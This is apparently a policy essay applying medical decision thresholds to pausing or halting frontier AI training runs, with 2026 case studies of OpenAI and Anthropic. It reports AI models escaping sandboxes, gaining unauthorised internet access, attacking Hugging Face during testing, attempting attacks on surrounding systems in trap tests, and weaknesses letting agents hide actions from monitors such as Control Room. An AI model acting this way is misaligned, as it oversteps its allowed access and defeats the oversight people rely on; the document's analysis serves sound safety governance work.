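These thresholds leave out the value of learning more before deciding. In 1975 the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published medicine's equivalent of K/A. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, it is the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating them are equally good. In 1980 they added the option of a test, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes as splitting the original threshold in two. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that the doctor does nothing below the test threshold, treats without testing above the treatment threshold, and tests in between.

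According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence treatment. Likewise, testing a model is pointless when the probability of danger is so low or so high that the result wouldn't change the decision on whether to halt. If a model is 0.3 per cent likely to be dangerous, a flag from the test used in earlier examples raises that to only 2.3 per cent, which is still too low for a halt. For the twenty ambiguous runs, where the probability starts at 20 per cent, even a pass leaves it too high to continue.

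For a training run, the equivalent of ordering a test is an investigative pause. Let C be the cost of the pause, s the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and f the share of harmless models that it flags by mistake. The developer always pays C. If the model is dangerous, the developer halts with probability s, at a cost of K, and otherwise suffers the harm A. If the model is harmless, the developer halts needlessly with probability f. The expected cost is:

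C + p × [s × K + (1 − s) × A] + (1 − p) × f × K

Continuing without a test has an expected cost of p × A, and halting at once costs K. Setting the formula equal to each of these gives the two thresholds:

- Pause and test if p is above (C + fK) / (s(A − K) + fK)
- Halt at once if p is above ((1 − f)K − C) / ((1 − s)(A − K) + (1 − f)K)

Suppose a pause to test the model costs $0.2 billion, and the test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If a halt costs $2 billion (K) and a missed danger costs $50 billion (A), the developer should pause when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.4/38.6, or about 1 per cent, and halt at once when it is above 1.6/11.4, or about 14 per cent.

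| Probability of danger | Continue | Pause and test | Halt at once | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.25 billion | $0.46 billion | $2 billion | Continue |
| 4% | $2 billion | $0.86 billion | $2 billion | Pause and test |
| 10% | $5 billion | $1.54 billion | $2 billion | Pause and test |
| 20% | $10 billion | $2.68 billion | $2 billion | Halt at once |

The 4 per cent threshold is therefore right only for a developer that cannot learn more about the danger. A developer that relied on it alone would continue a run with a 3 per cent chance of danger, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion, when a pause would cost half as much. It would also halt a run with a 10 per cent chance when a pause would probably be enough. A developer that can test for the danger still needs the threshold after the test, to decide whether the result justifies a sustained halt.

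Pausing to test is most valuable when the probability of danger is exactly 4 per cent, where continuing and halting are equally costly. The pause then saves $1.14 billion. If the pause itself cost more than about $1.34 billion, it would not be worthwhile at any probability.

The calculation assumes that no harm occurs during the test. That is a strong assumption, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them. A thief could also steal the model during the pause, or the developer might test it without stopping the run. The thresholds move closer together as the test becomes more dangerous, more expensive or less accurate:

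| Change to the example | Pause and test above | Halt at once above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 14% |
| A tenth of the harm can occur during the test | 1.2% | 10% |
| Half of the harm can occur during the test | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| The pause costs $1 billion | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Half of the dangerous models imitate harmless ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| The test flags 95% of dangerous models | 0.9% | 38% |

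The last row applies to the twenty ambiguous runs, each 20 per cent likely to be dangerous. With the original test, the regulator should halt all twenty at once, at a cost of $40 billion. With the better test, pausing all twenty and halting only those it flags would have an expected cost of about $25 billion. If the better test doesn't exist yet, the regulator should halt the runs and have someone build it in the meantime.

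Developers also have to decide when to test. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model has grown by a set factor, and whenever the model shows a listed capability. In 2025 OpenAI's framework required new tests each time effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise adding a margin of safety to thresholds because estimates are uncertain. A margin makes sense for the growth between tests, since a model just below a dangerous level today may pass it before the next test. But the developer should not also lower the 4 per cent threshold because it is unsure what the model can do, since the probability it compares with that threshold already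 includes this doubt.

Adding monitoring to the choices gives a ladder of responses for the running example:

| Response | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Continue as before | Danger is less than 0.5% likely |
| Closer monitoring | Danger is 0.5% to 1.2% likely |
| Investigative pause | Danger is 1.2% to 14% likely |
| Sustained halt | Danger is more than 14% likely |
| Finding of breach | Misconduct is more than 75% likely, however dangerous the model is |

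### OpenAI's summer of pauses

OpenAI took several of these steps in 2026 and published its reasons. In one case, a limited group inside the company was using a model trained for long tasks when the model began to fail in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to investigate, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

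The Hugging Face attack led to a broader stop. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra, which had no part in the attack, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which Astra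 acted as an agent.

On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. The large run restarted on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating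 system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI's new safety practices as a response to Astra. But OpenAI's August post cites both Astra and the attack as reasons for slowing down, and its *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the attack.

| Step | Date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Just after the July attack | The attack |
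| Pause Astra work with weak security and monitor all its agents | 7 August | Astra's capability |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Disclosed 18 August | The attack |
| Hold back the largest run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Place Astra at the Critical level | 1 September | Astra's capability |
| Restrict access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | At release | Astra's capability |

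OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced its strongest finding about Astra. This order can make sense because company frameworks usually require two findings for a halt, that the model has a dangerous capability and that the safeguards are inadequate. The attack had proved that OpenAI's research environment was inadequate, but by September the company believed it had repaired the environment, though it was now sure what Astra could do. Suppose that in early August it thought Astra was 40 per cent likely to have the capability and the safeguards were 95 per cent likely to be inadequate. The combined probability would be 38 per cent. If the figures were 99 and 10 per cent by September, the combined probability would have fallen to about 10 per cent, even though the evidence about Astra had become much stronger.

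### What OpenAI must have believed

We can also use the same arithmetic in reverse, to infer from OpenAI's actions what it must have believed if it was weighing costs consistently. The costs here are rough guesses, because OpenAI says only that the new security measures have "incurred great cost and delays".

The step on 7 August is easy to justify. Suppose "cannot rule out" meant a 5 per cent chance that the danger was real, and pausing the less secure work on Astra cost $100 million. The pause was worthwhile if it would avert at least $2 billion of expected harm were the danger real. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, that means making it 0.02 percentage points less likely in that case.

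When OpenAI paused for two weeks, the attack had already happened, so the company knew that its models could break out and did not have to rely on a doubtful probability. At the earlier price of $500 million a month for 100,000 idle chips, the pause cost about $230 million. A 50% chance of another attack causing $500 million of damage would have been enough to justify the pause.

Restarting the large run implies stronger beliefs. Astra almost certainly had the capability, so the combined probability of danger was roughly the probability that the safeguards would fail. At the running example's costs, OpenAI should have restarted only if it thought that probability was below about 1 per cent, or below 4 per cent if it had no useful tests left to run. Another month of delay would have cost about $500 million in idle chips. If that were the only cost, the restart implies that OpenAI expected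 the extra month to lower the chance of a $200 billion disaster by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If the delay would also have reduced its lead, OpenAI could have accepted a larger risk.

Its evidence for such confidence included a test, modelled on the attack, that used traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but seeing no attempts in testing is only weak evidence that a model won't make them on rare occasions.

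The restricted release is the easiest step to understand, because restricting a release can suit a company's own interests when halting a run does not. Access for advanced cybersecurity work went first to a small group of testers, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the model was at first available only to businesses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues' rough figures for Mythos Preview suggest that limiting a model to vetted customers, instead of offering it to everyone with safety filters, prevents about $39 billion of harm a year. A company that expected to bear only 2 per cent of that harm would still save nearly $800 million a year.

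### The autumn pauses

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Another model monitoring it caught the breach, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. The escape is evidence that the chance of a gap in the safeguards was higher than 1 per cent, but it doesn't prove that restarting in August was a mistake, since the monitoring worked.

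This pause closely resembles the one in the running example. At the earlier price for 100,000 idle chips, eleven days cost about $180 million, close to the example's $0.2 billion. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and reported that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

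In Pauker and Kassirer's scheme, a test that finds danger leads to treatment, which here would have meant a sustained halt. Instead, OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed training. A repair that costs $50 million and removes 99 per cent of the harm is better than a $2 billion halt, but only if somebody checks that it worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

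OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room, which must approve any output before a model produces it. It can stop a task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. Every task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe. Stopping one task disrupts less work than halting all training, so OpenAI can do it on weaker evidence.

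OpenAI also withheld a model because of how it behaved. In September it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI later said it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to do either for its whole next generation of models.

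Anthropic took a different view in August, when it said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the autumn it had decided that its next generation needed better safeguards, and it delayed pretraining until January. There was no model to test yet, so Anthropic could only start or wait, and the single threshold applies. If it saw at least a 4 per cent chance that the next model would be dangerous and the company's existing security inadequate, a $2 billion delay that would avert $50 billion in harm was worthwhile.

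The benefit of the delay depends on how Anthropic uses the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay is easier on the company but is only a partial halt.

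The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. OpenAI's decisions to restart rest on the same assumption, because repairs justify resuming only if they remove most of the danger. Repairs plausibly do that for a known flaw in a network, but not for a danger that nobody understands.

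### Expiry and renewal

A low threshold for an investigative pause makes sense only if the pause is short. In the running example, a pause that costs $0.2 billion is worth starting at a 1 per cent probability of danger, but if it lasts until it costs $1 billion, the probability needs to be 3.1 per cent. Any rule that lets someone stop a run on weak evidence should therefore set a date when the pause expires.

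The test results should be in by the end of the initial pause. The developer should then compare only the future losses from halting and continuing, because the money already spent is gone. If the probability of danger was 1 per cent at the start, a flag justifies a sustained halt, and after a pass the run should resume. A sustained halt thus takes stronger evidence than the initial pause, a probability of 4 per cent instead of 1. If the result is inconclusive and leaves the probability at 2 per cent, a second pause may be worthwhile, but only to run a different test, because repeating the first would probably produce the same errors.

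Later renewals may need even more evidence. If the $2 billion halt lasts four months, each month costs $0.5 billion and averts an average of $12.5 billion in harm, which gives the usual threshold of 4 per cent. If a fifth month would avert as much but cost $3 billion because a rival is about to take the lead, its threshold would be 24 per cent.

Requiring fresh evidence at each renewal has a serious weakness, because the developer controls most of the evidence. If a run was paused because it was 20 per cent likely to be dangerous and the developer then produced no results, automatic expiry would restart it with that probability unchanged. The time limit on a pause should therefore stop running whenever the developer withholds a required test or access to the model. When the limit is reached, the regulator should have to decide and give its reasons, and the run should resume only if the probability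 of danger is below the threshold.

Who may start a pause can also depend on how disruptive it would be. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that both technical staff and leaders should be able to call an emergency pause, while a board of technical experts would have binding authority over the project's main decisions, such as training a new model. The same division works for renewals, so an engineer who sees something alarming could stop a run for a few days, but only the board could extend the stop for months.

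A common objection is that in practice a pause meant to be short will either drag on or never happen. An official who lifts a halt will take the blame if something goes wrong, while few people notice the benefits lost when a needless halt continues. Temporary legal orders can also last a long time. The World Court's emergency order for Bosnia was in force for almost fourteen years. A company has the opposite incentive, since every extra day of a halt costs it money and it bears little of the harm from restarting too soon.

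If half of all investigative pauses turned into $2 billion halts whatever the tests found, the threshold for starting a pause would rise from 1 to 2.9 per cent, and the threshold for halting at once would fall only from 14 to 12 per cent. If instead the developer resumed training after half of all pauses whatever the tests found, the threshold for a pause would be about 1.5 per cent, but the threshold for halting at once would fall to 5.5 per cent. A regulator that fears its own reluctance to lift a halt should require slightly stronger evidence before calling a pause. One that expects the developer to ignore bad results should often skip the pause and order a sustained halt.

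Events in 2026 fit the second failure better than the first, although they cover only a few months and two companies. None of OpenAI's completed training pauses lasted more than a few weeks, and the company decided when to end each one. Anthropic has set a minimum length for its delay but no maximum, and Amodei says the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

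Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory. The delay itself is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, but the dates and the standard for ending it remain private. The company's share price rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence about K, because although the rise might suggest that investors expected the delay to cost little, funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day.

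A fixed wait avoids arguments about when to stop. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, a much longer version of its own 14-day rule on using a new model to help build the next. A wait set by law cannot quietly become permanent, and a developer cannot end it early because its tests look good. But it also delays harmless models, so it is worthwhile only if a typical new model is risky enough to justify a pause before anyone has tested it. Tech Trenches also points out a gap in the 14-day rule, which exempts safety work and lets Anthropic decide what counts as safety work.

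## False alarms, political abuse and concealment over repeated use

In the running example, a developer that halts a harmless run loses $2 billion. That developer and others who watched may also be slower to obey the next halt. A regulator who applies the same rule for years has to count this reduced compliance as part of the harm of each needless halt, because compliance will matter most when a dangerous model appears.

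### The price of lost compliance

RMS (2017), which models catastrophes for insurers, gives a simple way to estimate the lives lost when a false alarm makes people ignore a later warning. Suppose a coastal community has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous storm surge in the next 20 years, and a surge would put 5,000 people at grave risk. If a recent false alarm leads 1 per cent of them to ignore the evacuation order, the expected loss from the false alarm is five lives.

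The same method works for halts. When a developer ignores a correct halt, the public loses the $48 billion it would have gained from the halt. Suppose developers will face one dangerous run while they still remember a needless halt, and the memory makes them 2 percentage points less likely to comply. The needless halt then costs about $1 billion on top of the $2 billion. Like the damage from a wrongful accusation, this cost arises only when the halt was a mistake, so the threshold rises from 4 per cent to (2 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 5.9 per cent.

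In the earlier count of 1,000 runs, the regulator halted 99 harmless ones. If each of those halts costs an extra $1 billion in lost compliance, the total cost of the policy rises from $314 billion to $413 billion, which is still below the $500 billion cost of never halting. At about $1.9 billion each, the policy would be no better than never halting.

Missed dangers damage trust too. The threshold would return to 4 per cent only if a miss did $24 billion of damage to the rule's credibility for every $1 billion done by a needless halt. Evidence from volcanoes suggests the imbalance can be large. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976 and 1977, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed. It contrasts this with the failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and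 Whakaari in New Zealand, which drew criticism for years.

### Do people stop listening?

American tornado warnings are a good place to look for whether false alarms make people less responsive, because about three in four are false. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on natural hazards and found that most of it showed no loss of response. In 1996, for example, people in South Carolina evacuated for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter used the two storms to look for a "crying wolf" effect (University of Delaware, *July 1, 1998 Special Presentation*, 1998), and Trainor and colleagues list their study among those that found none.

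Some newer work points the other way. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that a high false alarm ratio in a region raised the likelihood of tornado deaths and injuries by 29 to 40 per cent, but they measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings. Trainor and colleagues asked people about their response within a month of a storm and found that fewer took any protective action in counties with more false alarms. A false alarm ratio ten points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of acting. The researchers urged significant caution about this result.

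Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter, although about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. A study summarised by PreventionWeb found instead that people who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate.

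Sources even describe the same experiment differently. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how people respond to winter weather warnings. PreventionWeb presents their experiment as the first evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, while Lim and colleagues cite it for finding that lowering the false alarm ratio made no significant difference. Both descriptions can be true if the effect exists but is small.

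One reason may be that people barely notice false alarms. In a survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false tornado alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. AI developers would notice, because a halt costs billions and only a handful of companies would ever receive one, whereas a tornado warning takes a family a few minutes in the basement.

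The town of Carnation, in Washington State, is a closer match. It lies below a dam, and its siren wrongly told people to evacuate eight times in four years. According to Nautilus, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and was eventually the only one there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But faulty equipment and careless work caused those alarms, and people seem to care about the reason for a false alarm. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41 per cent described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35 per cent as a warning without just cause. A regulator using a 4 per cent threshold can't avoid raising some reasonable false alarms, but it can avoid those caused by faulty tests.

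A developer also can't ignore a legal order the way a resident can ignore a siren. It would resist in other ways, such as cooperating more slowly and lobbying to repeal the law, and officials who had been wrong several times might hesitate to order another halt. On this evidence, $1 billion is a reasonable allowance for a well-explained halt and probably too little for several careless ones.

A regulator could easily include a probability in its halt orders. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people in LeClerc and Joslyn's research trusted warnings more, and followed them more often, when the warnings gave a probability. An order that says "this model has a 7 per cent chance of being able to attack a power grid" also remains accurate if the model turns out to be harmless, unlike one that calls the model dangerous. UCL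 Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) adds that an agency's openness helps to limit scepticism, so the regulator should publish what it learned from each needless halt.

Raising the threshold is the riskier remedy. American forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms since 2012, and the false alarm ratio has fallen, but Lim and colleagues note that the share of tornadoes detected in advance has fallen too.

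### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress, with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The claim that it made germ weapons in mobile laboratories rested mainly on one defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted inventing the story. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Searches afterwards found no stockpiles, and the war killed more than 100,000 Iraqis.

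This is a warning against treating a small chance as a certainty, not against low thresholds. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney argued in 2001 that the government should respond to even a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Under error-cost reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible harm can justify a limited response, such as an inspection, but anyone who treats that chance as a certainty can no longer tell when a more drastic response is too much. The inspections in Iraq were the equivalent of an investigative pause, and the United States and its allies cut them short.

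Some officials also treated the inspectors' failure to find weapons as proof that Iraq was hiding them well. But if finding a stockpile would have made it more likely that Iraq had weapons, finding none had to make it less likely. Suppose someone was 80 per cent sure that the stockpiles existed, and thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding them if they existed. Finding none should have reduced that confidence to 67 per cent. An AI regulator makes the same mistake if it counts a bad test result as evidence of danger and a good one as evidence of deception, unless it can say which result would reassure it.

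The invasion of Iraq resembles a halt order against a secretive state, because the accuser relied on its own intelligence and a defector and had reasons to want a particular answer. It is much less like a company pausing its own training run, since the company can resume the run later but nobody can undo a war. Iraq is therefore a strong argument for having the evidence judged independently, but a weak one for requiring near-certainty before a halt.

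The Iraq episode also shows how a false alarm can reduce compliance later. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, the British government asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle and lost by 13 votes. David Cameron, the prime minister, said in the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. The attack was real, and United Nations investigators confirmed that the weapon was sarin, a nerve agent.

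### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because simulated attack data used for training had got into the live system. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would start with so few missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

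Deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles is almost the opposite of deciding whether to halt a training run. Launching by mistake would start a nuclear war, while waiting does comparatively little harm because missiles on submarines would survive a first strike and could still retaliate. The threshold for launching is therefore close to certainty. Halting a training run by mistake leaves chips idle, so an automatic trigger that would be reckless for missiles can be sensible for a training run. OpenAI's Control Room, which blocks every request if it fails, works on that principle.

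The warning systems that feed these decisions are more comparable, because they also look for a rare event and produce mostly false alarms. The officers of 1979 avoided disaster because a separate set of sensors could contradict the first. AI testers can also use a separate check. Suppose the regulator gives every flagged run a second test with the same error rates as the first, and halts only if both flag the model. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, needless halts in the 1,000 runs fall from 99 to about 10, while correct halts fall from eight to between six and seven. The total cost falls from $314 billion to about $213 billion, or $234 billion if each second test requires a $0.2 billion pause. The benefit would be much smaller if the two tests shared a fault.

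Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he judged the new satellite system unreliable. The same doubt would have been wrong if the missiles had been real, so people may disbelieve an unreliable alarm even when it is correct.

### Accusing a rival

A halt helps the competitors of whoever has to stop. A government that is behind in AI could allege that its rival's model is dangerous, and if the threshold for proof is low, it would need little evidence to get a halt. If accusers face no penalty, that government would gain from the accusation even if it didn't believe it.

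The first protection is independent testing. An allegation should lead to an inspection by people whom neither side employs, and the decision to halt should rest on their probability estimate. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to let outsiders examine a developer's secrets, such as showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A state may still refuse inspection if it fears espionage more than embarrassment.

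Halts that bind all parties discourage false accusations, because the accuser must stop as well. But a country that is ahead might welcome a halt to preserve its lead, and a country with no large run under way gives up almost nothing. The treaty could require the accuser to stop an equivalent amount of computing, whatever it is using the chips for.

Fining governments for every allegation that turns out to be wrong would do more harm than good. Honest accusers who act on a 20 per cent probability of danger will be wrong four times in five, so a fine would deter most of the warnings that a low threshold is meant to encourage. Kaplow's point about chilling applies to accusers as much as to developers. Only a government that fabricated evidence or withheld what it knew should be penalised. Accusing a government of either is a separate allegation and needs to meet the higher standard of proof.

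Governments can also abuse halts at home, for instance by stopping a company's training run because the company has criticised them. The best protection is to apply the same tests and threshold to every developer and to publish the reasons for each halt. Courts should be able to review a halt quickly, but the run should stay stopped during the review, or developers will sue to gain time.

### Not looking for the danger

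A developer can avoid a halt by not testing its model. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent prior probability of danger, below the 4 per cent threshold, so the run continues if there is no test. The test from the earlier examples would flag the model 10.7 per cent of the time. Each halt costs $2 billion, so testing has an expected cost of $214 million. The public gains about $400 million on average from the test, because it catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. If the developer bears only 2 per cent of the harm, its share of that gain is $8 million, so it would expect to lose money by testing voluntarily.

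Treating a missing result as a flag reverses this. The table gives the expected cost of halts for a developer that already suspects what the test would find.

| Rule | Harmless model, tested | Harmless model, untested | Dangerous model, tested | Dangerous model, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing result changes nothing | $0.2 billion | Nothing | $1.6 billion | Nothing |
| A missing result leads to a halt | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
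| The same, and a fund repays 90% of needless halts after a full test | $0.02 billion | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |

Under the second rule, even a developer with a dangerous model does better by testing, since the test might miss the danger. A developer whose test equipment broke for innocent reasons can run the test during the halt.

That leaves the developer free to run the test badly. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information, and that outsiders often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. Independent testers therefore need to choose the tests themselves and measure the tests' detection rate on a model known to have the capability. Suppose poor testing lowers that rate from 80 to 40 per cent. With a 10 per cent prior, a pass on the good test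 lowers the probability that the model has the capability to 2.4 per cent, and the run continues. A pass on the bad test lowers it only to 6.9 per cent, and the run stops. If the regulator uses the measured rate, a developer that tests poorly therefore risks having its run stopped even when the model passes.

Testers also need some independence from whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, contracts to use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also call for a body to oversee auditors and for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

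Compensating developers for needless halts gives them less reason for concealment, just as governments pay farmers for healthy animals killed to contain a disease so that farmers will report outbreaks. Repaying 90 per cent of the cost of the 99 needless halts would take about $180 million for each of the 1,000 runs, which a levy on developers could cover. The halt threshold stays the same because the fund moves the cost of a halt without removing it. The fund should not repay the full cost, or a company with a failing project might welcome a halt. It should pay only after independent testers have cleared the model. This gives developers a reason to help build the better test, but a developer whose model nobody can clear gets no money, even if the model is harmless.

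### Who sets the threshold

Every figure above depends on judging how probable the danger is and how bad each mistake would be. At present the developer usually makes both judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making the second. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

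Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped if the chance of such a reaction had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later wrote that it had never been possible, but in either case a few physicists made the decision for everyone else.

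Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that scientists should report a probability and leave each user to decide what to do. For example, a scientist testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus may have enough evidence for a vet to vaccinate a monkey but not for a doctor to vaccinate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone, at least one of them gets the wrong advice. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for less serious uses.

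The case for this is even stronger with AI models, because several decisions depend on the same finding. In the running example, a 3 per cent chance of danger justifies closer monitoring and an investigative pause but not a sustained halt. A safety team that announced "dangerous" or "not dangerous" would mislead someone either way. "We cannot rule it out" is no better, because listeners have to guess how confident the team wanted to be.

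Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 3 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3 per cent, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached.

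For decisions to halt training, the practical form of Rudner's point matters more than the logical one. Testers make small choices that push the result one way or the other, such as whether to count a task as solved when the model needed a one-sentence hint. A related objection, in an abstract for the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2026 conference (AAP 2026), is that reporting probabilities doesn't separate facts from values, because scientists also help choose which actions and outcomes to consider. For example, a panel asked only about cyberattacks won't report on biological weapons.

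These objections show that the separation can't be complete. It is still worth having, because a tester's choice about hints might move a probability from 3 to 4 per cent, while the weight given to each kind of error can move a threshold from 4 to 40 per cent. In borderline cases, testers can give the result both ways and say which one they used.

In a workable division of labor, a technical panel would estimate the probability of danger, giving a range and its reasons. For each kind of danger, a political body would decide in advance what value to put on the losses from a halt, the harm a halt would avert and the allowance for lost compliance. The thresholds for halting would follow from those values. The political body should also choose which outcomes the panel must assess and decide what happens when the panel can give only a range. Within a country, this body could be the legislature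 or an agency answerable to it, and under a treaty it would be the member states. It should not be the developer, which bears most of the losses from a halt and little of the harm from a missed danger.

A body that decides how harmful a halt would be before it knows whose model is under examination can't exaggerate that harm to spare a favoured company or understate it to punish a critic. The harm can change, for example when a rival catches up, so the body should revise its estimate on a fixed schedule. If it departs from its own threshold in a particular case, it should have to do so openly and in writing.

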